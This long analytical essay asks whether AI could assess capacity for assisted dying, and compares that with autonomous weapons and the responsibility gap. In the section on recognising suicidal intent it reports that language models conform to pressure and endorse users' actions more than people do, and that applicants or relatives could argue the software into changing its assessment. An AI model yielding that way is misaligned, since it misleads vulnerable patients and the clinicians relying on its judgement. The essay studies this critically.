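Clinicians who use the same structured interview agree closely. Bilanakis, Vratsista and colleagues (2013), in *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment*, tested 39 psychiatric inpatients and found correlations between raters of 0.93 to 1 on individual items, where 1 is perfect agreement. In *Functional mental capacity, treatment as usual and time*, psychiatrists who jointly interviewed patients in a secure hospital reached a kappa above 0.946, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

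These figures probably overstate agreement in ordinary practice. Two psychiatrists at a joint interview hear the same answers, so the result doesn't show whether they would agree if each asked different questions on a different day. Kupsch and colleagues write that many clinicians don't use a standard procedure and that an assessor's own values may affect the result. In a 1997 study by Daniel Marson and colleagues, five doctors watched videotaped interviews with 29 people who had mild Alzheimer's disease. The doctors agreed about capacity only 56% of the time, with a kappa of 0.14.

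*Euthanasia and Assisted Suicide of Patients With Psychiatric Disorders in the Netherlands* (Kim, De Vries and Peteet, 2016) examined 66 psychiatric cases from 2011 to 2014 that the Dutch review committees had published. Doctors disagreed in 16 of them (24%). Eight disagreements involved the patient's competence, 13 involved whether further treatment was futile, and some involved both. In most of the 16, the assisted death went ahead with the disagreement unresolved.

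The cases also suggest how hard these judgements were. More than half of the reports mentioned loneliness or social isolation, and just over half of the patients had prominent personality disorders or difficulties. Thirty-seven patients had refused at least some treatment, 18 of them because they lacked motivation. A refusal like that could be a considered decision after years of failed treatment, or part of the illness. In seven cases no independent psychiatrist gave an opinion.

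The 24% figure can't be generalized to all such requests. Every patient in the sample had died with a doctor's help, so the study couldn't count disagreements that ended in refusal. The patients were also among the hardest to assess, and psychiatric cases made up less than 1% of Dutch assisted deaths in 2014. Doctors may disagree much less often when the patient has terminal cancer and no history of mental illness.

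### Would an AI be more consistent?

Nitschke relies on this kind of disagreement when he argues for replacing psychiatrists with software. He told proto.life that the AI test should take one or two hours and give the same result if the person repeats it later.

Some evidence suggests that software can be more consistent than people. *Optimizing ChatGPT's Interpretation and Reporting of Delirium Assessment Outcomes* asked two versions of ChatGPT and human experts to score written cases for delirium, an acute state of confusion. The experts' scores varied more than ChatGPT's on most cases. On one, GPT-4 gave a score of 15 in all five trials, while the experts' scores ranged from 12 to 17. The experts and both versions of ChatGPT still reached the right overall conclusion, so the difference in consistency did not affect the diagnosis.

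Consistency does have moral value, because it is unfair to help one patient and refuse another who is alike in every relevant way just because they saw different psychiatrists. A consistent error may also be easier to find and correct than a scattered one. But finding it requires a reference known to be correct, just as an owner needs a known weight to discover that a bathroom scale always reads five kilos too heavy. Assessments of capacity have no such reference, and Kupsch and colleagues describe the difficulty of defining a gold standard as a known problem.

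Nitschke's plan to initially check the AI against a psychiatrist has the same difficulty. Agreement with a psychiatrist would prove little if psychiatrists are as biased and inconsistent as he says, and if their judgement is good enough to validate the software, he has a weaker case for replacing them. A panel of assessors from different backgrounds would be a better comparison, though its members could all make the same mistake.

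A more specific flaw in the criteria he adopted is that they require a pass on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of cognitive functions such as memory and orientation. Kupsch and colleagues note that it is unsuitable for assessing decision-making capacity. A patient with early Alzheimer's whose memory is failing may still appreciate the situation and reason about it well. Someone severely depressed could also pass the test if they know the date and can count backwards. His criteria also cover understanding, reasons for the decision and undue influence, so a high score alone wouldn't be enough.

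*Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence in medical decision making* is more hopeful. It acknowledges that the lack of a universal objective standard for capacity might seem to make assessing it unsuitable for computers, but replies that language models can consider an enormous number of variables at once. This ability might help a model notice a pattern that a tired doctor would miss, but it doesn't settle how much hopelessness is compatible with a free decision, which is partly a question of values.

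### What have studies of language models found?

No published study seems to have tested a language model on real requests for assisted dying. The closest studies used invented patients, and many of the models they tested are now old, so newer ones might do better.

Mugu (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, gave three models from 2024 44 hypothetical cases about patient autonomy, each with a yes-or-no question. Six concerned capacity to consent and seven concerned refusing treatment. In one, an older man with chest pain was distressed but fully oriented and refused to let an ambulance crew treat him, and the question was whether the crew should take him to hospital anyway. Five doctors answered the same questions, and the study used their majority view as the standard.

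The doctors agreed well with each other, with a kappa of 0.77, and so did the models, with 0.73. But the models didn't agree much with the doctors. ChatGPT matched the majority view in 27 of the 44 cases, LLaMA in 26 and Gemini in 22, the number expected from tossing a coin. Mugu then refined the instructions and questions until the models matched the doctors in 38 to 40 cases. The improvement shows how much wording matters, but it was measured on the same 44 cases, so we can't tell from it how the refined versions would do on new ones.

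Models have done better at recognising psychiatric symptoms. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* tested ten models on transcripts of three simulated interviews, with patients who appeared to have depression, mania or schizophrenia. The models rated each patient on 100 items, as did 108 early-career clinicians who watched full recordings. A panel of experts supplied the reference answers. The two best models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, were right on 72% of items, ahead of nearly two-thirds of the clinicians. On depression, GPT-5.1 scored 81% and the clinicians averaged 79%.

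Clinicians and models also made different errors. Clinicians tended to report symptoms that weren't there, while the models more often marked items as impossible to assess. In an assisted dying assessment, that caution could be useful if it sent the case to a doctor, but less so if the only output were pass or fail. According to idw's *Study Provides Initial Evidence of AI's Potential in Psychopathological Assessment* (2026), the institute that led the study says the results don't suggest that such tools can replace medical judgement, and says further studies need real patients.

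Judgements that depend on values may be harder. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human experts on how much support to allocate to people with neurodevelopmental disorders. The models were inconsistent in the way that people are. Their self-ratings of intellectual humility were higher than the experts', with an average score of 41 against 29, but were unrelated to how consistent their decisions were, so a machine's expressions of doubt don't necessarily make it more reliable.

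### Recognising suicidal intent

Early results on recognising suicide risk were mixed. *Applications of large language models in psychiatry*, a systematic review, describes studies in which GPT-3.5 often underestimated the risk and GPT-4's assessments came close to those of mental health professionals. In a 2025 study of how chatbots respond to questions about suicide, Ryan McBain and colleagues asked three chatbots 30 questions, 100 times each, after 13 clinicians had rated how risky each question was. The chatbots never directly answered the highest-risk questions, but they didn't meaningfully distinguish between the middle levels of risk.

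To assess requests for assisted dying, a machine would need to do more than recognise suicidal intent. A general chatbot can treat any sign of that intent as a reason to interrupt and direct the person to help. But everyone who applies for an assisted death has said that they want to die, so an assessor has to distinguish a settled decision from a crisis, and the two can sound alike in one conversation. Critics quoted by Farrant fear that software would mistake emotional distress for informed consent. A clinician who has known the patient for months has an advantage because they can compare what the patient says now with what they said earlier.

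A second worry is that models tend to yield to the people they talk to. In *A controlled trial examining large Language model conformity in psychiatric assessment*, Shoval, Gigi and colleagues (2025) adapted Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people gave obviously wrong answers because everyone else in the room had. They put GPT-4o under similar pressure in three tasks with different levels of diagnostic certainty, and concluded that developers need ways to keep a model's judgement independent. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that the 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did.

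A determined patient could argue with the software until it changed its assessment. A relative sitting beside the patient could also sway it by correcting the answers. Designers could make the software harder to persuade, but it would still need to revise its assessment when a patient gave a good reason, such as a religious belief that explained a strange answer. Clinicians also yield to pressure, and no study seems to have compared how easily clinicians and software are swayed when they assess a request to die.

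### A thousand applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for an assisted death and 100 of them lack capacity. A test gives the right answer for 90% of the people who have capacity and 90% of those who don't. These figures are invented to illustrate what "90% accurate" would mean.

| Applicants | Pass | Turned away |
|---|---|---|
| 100 who lack capacity | 10 | 90 |
| 900 who have capacity | 810 | 90 |

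Ten people without capacity would be cleared to die. Ninety people with capacity would be refused, so half of the 180 refusals would be wrong. A refused patient can ask for a second assessment, though perhaps after weeks of suffering they had hoped to avoid. For the ten wrongly cleared, the mistake can be corrected only if someone notices it before they die.

The result depends on how many applicants lack capacity. In *Medical Decision-Making Incapacity among Newly Diagnosed Older Patients with Hematological Malignancy*, 28 of 114 older patients with blood cancer, or 24.6%, had at least some incapacity when tested. Half of the 28 had only the mildest level, and none was asking to die, so the figure may not apply to people who want an assisted death. But if 250 of the 1,000 applicants lacked capacity, the same test would pass 25 of them.

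A stricter test would wrongly pass fewer people but refuse more who qualify. Data cannot determine how many wrongful refusals are acceptable to prevent one wrongful death. In case C, someone has to choose that threshold before the first patient applies.

Repeated attempts can let more people without capacity pass. If people could take an online test as often as they liked, and each attempt were independent and 90% accurate, about 41 of the 100 without capacity would pass at least once in five tries. Applicants might also learn which answers worked. A perfectly consistent machine would do better, because it would give the same person the same result every time. But it would also wrongly pass the same ten people every time, so repeating the test would never expose the mistakes.

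Requiring two assessments to agree would protect people much better than relying on one, provided the two made different mistakes. If both were 90% accurate and their errors were independent, only one of the 100 would wrongly pass both, but at least one assessment would wrongly refuse 171 of the 900. Software could provide one assessment and a clinician the other. Two copies of the same model would offer little of this protection, and two psychiatrists trained in the same way might also share some blind spots.

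### When the patient can no longer confirm the wish

All of this assumes the patient can answer questions. Someone with advanced dementia may have written years earlier that they would want euthanasia, and may now be unable to understand what they wrote. In the Netherlands, a written directive can replace a spoken request when the patient can no longer express their will.

The leading Dutch case concerned a 74-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. She had signed a directive asking for euthanasia, and a later version said she wanted it when she herself thought the time was right. By 2016 she was living in a nursing home and had lost the capacity to decide. She sometimes said she wanted to die and at other times said it was too soon. Her doctor consulted the family and independent doctors, concluded that the directive applied, and gave her a sedative without telling her. During the procedure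 the woman began to get up, and relatives held her while the doctor completed it.

Prosecutors brought charges, arguing that the doctor should have tried harder to find out what the woman wanted at that point. A court in The Hague cleared the doctor in 2019, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the ruling in April 2020. It held that a doctor may follow a directive the patient can't confirm, if the patient is suffering unbearably and the other legal conditions are met. The doctor must work out what the patient intended from all the circumstances, not just the directive's literal words. The doctor must also watch for anything the patient says or does that suggests the directive wasn't written for their present condition.

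Judging that someone has chosen death would be hard for a machine. It would have to decide what "when I think the time is right" means once the writer can no longer think about it. It would also have to decide whether a movement was a refusal, as Canada's exception requires. Doctors disagree about these judgments too, and many people believe that the Dutch doctor should have stopped. A robot could follow a simpler rule and stop at any sign of resistance. That would be safer, but involuntary movements would also stop it, so some people would not get the death they had asked for in writing.

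Scholars disagree about whether a person's earlier or current wishes should count. Ronald Dworkin thought that earlier values should generally govern, because they express how the person wanted their whole life to go. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that the current patient may have different interests, and may be content. Better software might show more clearly what the person once valued or how they feel today, but it can't settle this disagreement.

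### How do patient preference predictors work?

Patients often lose capacity without leaving a directive, and doctors then usually ask a relative what treatment the patient would have wanted. In a 2006 review that pooled 16 studies, David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives and other chosen representatives correctly predicted patients' answers to questions about hypothetical illnesses only about 68% of the time.

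Shalowitz and colleagues then proposed a statistical alternative. A computer would predict a patient's wishes from what people of similar age, sex and background had said they wanted in a similar situation. Mugu summarises the main criticism, that the method relies on statistics about other people instead of the patient's own preferences. For example, two sisters of similar age and income may want opposite things.

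In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a more personal version, the personalised patient preference predictor (P4). It would adapt a language model to the patient's own material, such as records of earlier treatment decisions, to create a "digital twin" that could answer on the patient's behalf. Thousands of emails might give the model plenty to learn from, but people rarely discuss dying in them and may write differently to a manager than to a daughter.

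P4 began as an untested proposal, and there seems to be no published test of any predictor on requests for assisted dying. Testing one would be difficult because researchers can compare its predictions with what people say about a hypothetical illness, but healthy people often misjudge how they would feel after losing abilities they now value. A predictor that is very accurate about what a person would say at 60 might therefore be wrong about what they would want at 80.

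Even an accurate predictor would make many mistakes if few people wanted euthanasia. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 people with advanced dementia would want it in their present condition, and that a predictor is right about 90% of those who would and 90% of those who wouldn't. It would select 45 of the 50 but also 95 of the other 950, so about two-thirds of the people it selected wouldn't want euthanasia. A system that considered only people who had already asked would avoid many of these mistakes, because people who have asked are much more likely to want to die.

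### Can a prediction replace a request?

Supporters could say that respecting people means giving them what they would want, using whatever method predicts that most accurately. Hospitals already let relatives guess what a patient would want when deciding whether to continue life-sustaining treatment. If software guesses better, it might seem inconsistent to trust a son's guess and ignore the software, especially when the son is exhausted or stands to inherit. Doing nothing can also be unkind, because a patient who would have hated their present condition may have to live in it for years.

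When a patient is unconscious, doctors must either treat or not treat, and they have no consent for either, so a prediction helps them choose. Assisted dying is different because nobody has to choose it. If the patient never asked to die, doctors can still relieve pain, reduce distress and stop treatment that no longer helps. These measures may not be enough for every patient, which is what makes the case difficult, but they allow doctors to decline to kill a patient without abandoning them.

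A request also gives permission, which a prediction can't. An estate agent might correctly predict that a woman would sell her house for a certain price, but the agent would still need her permission to sell it, because she has authority over the house. Personal autonomy includes the same kind of authority over one's own death. People also work out what they want through the process of asking, which a prediction skips, and some later withdraw the request.

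In *Algorithmic care*, Batôt and Belli (2025) reach a similar conclusion from the work of Peter Singer, a utilitarian who supports voluntary euthanasia. On their reading, a preference has moral authority because the person formed it through informed reflection, and a statistical prediction lacks that authority. Singer accepts euthanasia for some patients who can't form a preference and never expressed one, but he justifies it by their suffering, not by a guess at what they would have chosen. People who want to allow euthanasia without a request would have to defend it on the same grounds, and calling a prediction "consent" would hide the fact that the patient never made a request.

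A predictor could still help where a request exists but is unclear. If a patient had written "when I can no longer recognise my family" in a directive, years of their letters might show whether they meant occasional confusion or a lasting loss. Doctors could weigh the predictor's interpretation alongside what relatives and carers said, though they might give it too much weight because it came with a percentage. It should not override signs that the patient now wants to live.

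Prediction may be most useful much earlier. Batôt and Belli describe a system at an American cancer practice that identifies patients at high risk of dying within 30 days and alerts a care coordinator, who can arrange a conversation about end-of-life care. Similar software for dementia could prompt a doctor to have that conversation while the patient can still take part, and to ask what should happen if they later seem content.

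## What does the debate on autonomous weapons show?

For about twenty years, people have argued over whether a machine could judge whom it may lawfully kill in war. A weapon can't interview anyone, so its task is very different from assessing a patient. But this debate produced the first detailed defence of the claim that a machine would make fewer mistakes than a person, and critics have had longer to answer that claim here.

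### Arkin's case for robots in war

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the late 2000s that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do. His main reason is that a robot doesn't have to protect itself. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may fire on a car that fails to slow down, because he could die if he waits and the driver turns out to be a bomber. A robot can wait, since the army would lose only a machine. It also wouldn't act out of anger or a desire for revenge. Arkin adds that people under stress tend to see what they expect and ignore evidence against it, and that a robot could combine information from many sensors faster than they can.

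Arkin points to a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. Fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. About a tenth said they had mistreated non-combatants, for example by hitting someone or damaging property unnecessarily. These figures are good evidence that people behave badly in war, but they don't show that a robot would behave better, which Arkin treats as a hypothesis. He thinks robots should have to do better than soldiers, not be perfect, and he has supported a moratorium on their use until they can. He had in mind narrow jobs, such as clearing buildings, with robots working alongside soldiers.

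Governments make similar claims. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate said that autonomous weapons have big advantages and could reduce harm in war, but he offered no data.

### Can a machine tell whom it may attack?

The laws of war require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them, as Anews explains in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make such complex assessments.

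It is hard to tell civilians from combatants because many fighters don't wear uniforms, and a man with a rifle may be a fighter, a police officer or a farmer guarding his animals. A soldier who knows the area might tell which he is from how his neighbours treat him. Even a fighter is not a lawful target if he is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, raises this problem in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

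The status of objects can change too. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before a weapon strikes it. The person who approved the bus as a target may have been right at the time. Assisted dying has the same problem when a patient loses capacity or has second thoughts after a clinician signs the authorisation.

The rule of proportionality is harder still for software to apply. It forbids commanders to attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software could estimate how many people are in a building, but the value of destroying it depends on the wider plan, and the law doesn't specify how many deaths a given military advantage would justify. A commander could set a limit on civilian harm in advance, which would leave the moral judgement with a human, but the limit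 might no longer be reasonable when the weapon struck.

Arkin's defenders can fairly reply that soldiers get these judgements wrong too. They can also propose limiting autonomous weapons to places with few civilians and to targets that are easy to recognise, such as warships. The ICRC itself accepts some uses of that kind. The strongest objections are to weapons that select people as targets.

### What do we know about errors in automated targeting?

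Some of the best-documented errors date from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. According to the British military inquiry into the Tornado's loss, the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The Patriot's human crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, with little information beyond what the system displayed.

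It is unclear whether drones attacked people autonomously in Libya in 2020. A UN panel of experts wrote in 2021 that drones or autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters. The panel didn't say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone without a human command, or explain how it knew what mode the drones were in, though some news reports called this the first autonomous killing. The manufacturer says that an operator has to approve an attack.

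The evidence from Gaza is about target lists rather than autonomous weapons. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. An internal check of several hundred selections reportedly found that about 10% were wrong. The officers said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. Israel's military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence.

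If the 10% figure is right and applied to the whole list, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people. No independent source has confirmed the figure, and the public doesn't know what the officers counted as an error. The reported arrangement is also the reverse of case B, because a machine did much of the authorising while people kept the formal decision and carried out the attack.

Reports from more recent wars don't establish how accurate these systems are. Stop Killer Robots, in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), says that armies are using autonomous weapons in Ukraine and cites reports linking American military AI to civilian harm in Iran. The group campaigns for a treaty, and a reported link to harm doesn't show how often the systems make errors. Anews points out that public information often doesn't show how far humans were involved in an attack. No army seems to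 have published a fair comparison of the errors soldiers and machines make in the same task, which is the evidence required to support Arkin's argument.

### Where do the rules stand in December 2026?

No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons, though the existing laws of war apply to them. States have discussed new rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that covers landmines and blinding lasers, among other weapons. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

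On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, a CCW expert group agreed on a set of elements for a possible agreement. The group's earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon can still count as autonomous if a human has set the parameters of its targets. A United Nations transcript of the group's closing session records the same point about a category of targets, that a system still falls under the definition if it chooses which objects within the category to attack.

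The agreed elements include human judgement and control over these weapons, but Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. In an August paper, the ICRC had proposed that the group ban any autonomous weapon that a person's presence could trigger and limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The draft at that point contained neither rule.

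The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. According to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* says that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement and that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate".

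The result leaves the legal status of any future agreement open. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls the result a "significant achievement" and says a binding treaty is still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate such a treaty.

Most governments want to go further than the CCW has. The General Assembly passed its first two resolutions on these weapons by 152 votes to 4 in 2023 and 166 to 3 in 2024 (Human Rights Watch, *Killer Robots*, 2024). The second resolution only arranged informal consultations. In 2025, a further resolution asked the CCW to finish its work "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). By October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee were ready to call for negotiations. The five that voted against were the United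 States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*, 2026). Such resolutions carry political weight but are not legally binding.

The January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and again before use. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

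AI companies have set their own limits, which differ and can change. Google removed a promise not to build weapons from its AI principles in February 2025. A year later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused a Pentagon demand to let the military use them in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might one day be important for national defence, but that today's AI wasn't reliable enough. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

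OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon around the same time. Under the terms it published, the military won't use the company's AI to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That may permit more than it seems to, because the 2023 directive doesn't require human approval for every attack.

### How is an assisted death different?

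In assisted dying, consent affects the evidence as well as the justification. People hide from weapons, whereas a patient who wants help usually wants the assessor to understand them. The patient can answer questions for hours, and the assessor can come back the next day. A machine assessing a patient would therefore have much more evidence than a weapon's sensors provide, but its mistakes would be harder to find. After an air strike, investigators can sometimes establish whether the person killed was a fighter or a civilian, but they have no comparable way to establish whether a dead patient had the mental capacity to make the decision.

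A weapon also faces an opponent who adapts. Once soldiers work out how it recognises targets, they can disguise themselves or build decoys, so a weapon that did well in tests may do badly a few months later. A robot inserting a needle into a patient's vein has no such opponent, so trials of the performing step are a better guide to later results. The authorising step is more vulnerable to this kind of adaptation, because applicants can learn which answers pass a test and relatives can coach them.

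Armies' best reason for leaving humans out of the decision to fire is time pressure, since a missile may arrive before anyone can decide how to respond. An enemy can also jam the signal between a drone and its pilot. Neither reason applies to a hospital deciding whether a patient may die. Requests typically take weeks, so a doctor has time to visit. Complications can require a quick response, which is a reason to keep a clinician in the room or give them a machine that helps, but not to let a machine authorise the death.

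A weapon can kill dozens of people in one mistaken attack, while a robot that assists a death puts one patient at risk at a time. But many hospitals could use the same software and repeat the same error. Suppose that software had authorised all 8,720 assisted deaths reported in the Netherlands in 2022 and was wrong about one in every 1,000. About nine people would have died wrongly that year. They would have died in different towns, and most of their relatives would probably have believed they wanted to die. People might take much longer to notice this pattern than a single mistaken attack that killed dozens.

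Assisted dying also offers a better chance to stop than an attack does. Some drones can break off an attack, but nobody can call back a shell. A patient can withdraw at any point before the performing step begins, and a clinician can put the equipment away. The closest equivalent in war to a patient's withdrawal is surrender. A soldier who drops his weapon and raises his hands must not be attacked, just as a patient who says "wait" must not be given the drug. Both may have only seconds to make themselves understood, and their signals can be ambiguous, as when a wounded soldier can't raise his arms or a drowsy patient only turns away.

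### Which conclusions carry over?

A ban on machines that kill people without their consent wouldn't settle case B, in which a patient asks to die, a clinician confirms the request and authorises the death, and a robot performs it. Someone could fully support the ICRC's ban and still accept case B. The CCW definition supports a similar distinction between case B, where the robot doesn't choose who will die, and case C, where it decides which applicants meet its designers' criteria, much as a weapon picks targets within a category. This is only a comparison, since the CCW deals with weapons in armed conflict and doesn't regulate hospitals.

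Some statements in the weapons debate are broad enough to apply to medicine. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* quotes Egypt's representative as saying in 2023 that an algorithm must not fully control decisions that involve killing or harming humans. He was talking about weapons, but taken literally, the principle would rule out case C and allow case B. The principle doesn't explain why a person's consent should make no difference, so a defender of case C could reasonably ask for a further argument.

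The doubts about machine judgement do apply to case C. There is no agreed measure of "excessive" civilian harm, "unbearable" suffering, or how much family pressure makes a choice unfree. Longer interviews would help establish the facts, but someone would still have to decide where to set the threshold. Defenders of autonomous weapons can avoid part of this problem by limiting the weapons to targets such as tanks or radars. A defender of case C might accept only the clearest patients, perhaps those with terminal cancer, a long-standing wish to die and no history of mental illness. But a tank can be identified largely by its shape, whereas to find out that a patient is a clear case, the robot would first have to rule out depression and pressure, which are among the hardest things to judge.

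Arkin's standard also applies to assisted dying. Doctors make mistakes, so it would be unfair to demand perfection from a robot, and researchers should compare it with doctors doing the same job. His reasons for expecting the robot to do better are less convincing here. Doctors helping a patient die aren't in danger, and they don't usually act out of fear or anger. They may be tired or prejudiced, or disagree about whether a patient has the capacity to decide, but a machine's lack of self-interest doesn't show that it would judge capacity better.

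Other objections to autonomous weapons don't depend on how accurate the machines are. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a killing that an autonomous weapon chose, and Peter Asaro, Christof Heyns and Noel Sharkey argue in different ways that such killing violates human dignity. The consent of the person who dies might weaken the argument from dignity, but it doesn't determine who should be held responsible for a mistake.

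The problem of surrender applies to case B if the clinician leaves and the robot alone has to detect whether the patient has changed their mind. Armies sometimes accept the risk of missing a surrender because sending a soldier closer could get the soldier killed. A clinician faces no such danger by staying beside the patient.

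## Who is responsible when a machine ends a life?

In the Dutch dementia case, prosecutors had a doctor to charge, and the court could hear that doctor's reasons for going ahead. If a robot had done the same thing on its own, prosecutors would first have had to work out whom to charge. Some philosophers think there could be nobody to charge, which would leave a responsibility gap.

### Where does the gap come from?

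Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He holds that people are responsible only for what they can control. The maker of an ordinary machine transfers control to the user through a manual that describes what the machine will do. Someone who burns their house down while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory disrupts this division, because its behaviour comes to depend on what happens to it in use, which no manual can describe.

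One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, for use in rural areas with no senior pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also makes it raise more false alarms. If it wrongly tells a healthy person that they have cancer, Matthias thinks the programmer did the best anyone could and doesn't deserve the blame. An expert could check every result, but a place with such an expert wouldn't need the program. Tonkens's argument from access has the same difficulty. A robot would be most useful to patients who can't find a willing doctor, but those patients would also have no doctor to check it.

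Matthias also thinks that many useful machines have to keep learning while in use. A lift system in a tower block, for instance, must adapt when a week-long conference fills one floor. A robot for assisted dying does not need to learn this way. Its manufacturer could freeze the software, test that version and release a new one only after new tests. This would narrow the responsibility gap but not close it, since a frozen neural network can still respond unexpectedly to a patient unlike any in the tests.

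Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned the problem into an argument against autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who are clearly trying to surrender. Applied to any machine that kills, his argument goes roughly like this:

1. It is wrong to kill by a means that typically leaves nobody who can fairly answer for an unjust death.
2. People can fairly answer only for what they could foresee or control.
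3. The designers of an autonomous machine can't foresee or control its choices.
4. Neither can the person who sends it into action.
5. The machine can't answer for its choices either, because nobody can punish something that can't suffer.
6. So nobody can fairly answer for the machine's unjust killings, and it is wrong to use it.

Sparrow compares the designers to parents, who don't answer for what their children do after leaving home. An officer who orders artillery fire answers for shells that land in the wrong place, but Sparrow thinks the comparison with autonomous weapons eventually fails because they choose their own targets. People could fine the machine, lock it up or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if the machine suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy. He likens such weapons to child soldiers, who can make choices but can't fully answer for them.

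The premise about unjust deaths is based on respect. Sparrow thinks that even an enemy's life is valuable enough that someone should accept responsibility for taking it, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. A patient who wanted to die, and died as they wished, may have no complaint, but a patient who had changed their mind has as strong a claim to this respect as any soldier, and so do their relatives.

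Sparrow's robots can form and revise their own beliefs and values, whereas the robot in case B only carries out an authorised task. Even the robot in case C might only apply criteria that other people wrote. Matthias's version of the responsibility gap requires only a machine whose makers can't predict what it will do, so it is more relevant to any robot that a company might build soon.

### Can someone accept the blame in advance?

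Champagne and Tonkens reply to Sparrow in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2013), published two years before Tonkens's chapter on assisted dying. They accept that somebody must answer for unjust deaths, and that neither the programmer nor the machine can. But they deny premise 2, that control or foresight is the only fair basis for responsibility, and argue that consent can be another.

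Champagne and Tonkens propose that a president or general agree, before any robot goes into action, to take the blame for whatever it does. They call this "blank check" responsibility and compare it to the position of a ship's captain, who answers for the officers on board as part of the job. The person who signs the agreement would get the praise too. In their view, the robots shouldn't be used if nobody will sign. They don't endorse such weapons, and they suggest asking serving officers whether they would accept the terms.

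A hospital could ask its medical director to sign for every death a robot carried out. The director would then have a strong reason to study the test results and keep a clinician at the bedside, and relatives would know whom to confront.

But agreeing to take a punishment doesn't make someone guilty. A mother may offer to go to prison for her son's burglary, but the court will refuse because she didn't commit it. Champagne and Tonkens could point out that the director, unlike the mother, chose to use a machine that might kill wrongly. The director would then deserve blame for a careless choice, though, and signing a form in advance would add little. The agreement works better for duties that people can properly take on for others, such as explaining what happened, paying the family or resigning. It also has to be voluntary. Champagne and Tonkens say that if someone is forced to sign, the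 responsibility arguably falls on whoever forced them, which matters in hospitals, where a junior doctor may find it hard to refuse.

### Robots, bridges and drugs

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) deny premise 4, that the person who sends the machine into action can't answer for its choices. They argue against Sparrow using his own comparison, a commander who arms children and sends them to fight. The commander is plainly responsible for the people the children kill, because it is negligent to give a weapon to someone without the moral competence to use it. By the same reasoning, a hospital that let a robot judge decision-making capacity, without good evidence that it could, would be responsible for the deaths the robot wrongly authorised, even if nobody could have predicted which patients would die.

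They also deny premise 1, because they think it can be right to use a system that occasionally causes a death for which nobody is to blame. Their example is a bridge. Officials decide how reliable it must be, engineers build it to that standard, and drivers are supposed to keep to the weight limit. If a seven-ton truck brings down a five-ton bridge, the driver is to blame. If the concrete had too much sand in it, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if a once-in-300-years flood destroys the bridge, there may be nobody to blame, because making it strong enough would have used money better spent elsewhere.

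Simpson and Müller require military robots to expose civilians to less risk than human soldiers would, and to keep that risk as low as technology allows. For assisted dying, requiring the lowest feasible risk counts against leaving the robot alone in case B, since a clinician at the bedside is a reasonable precaution, even if not a technological one.

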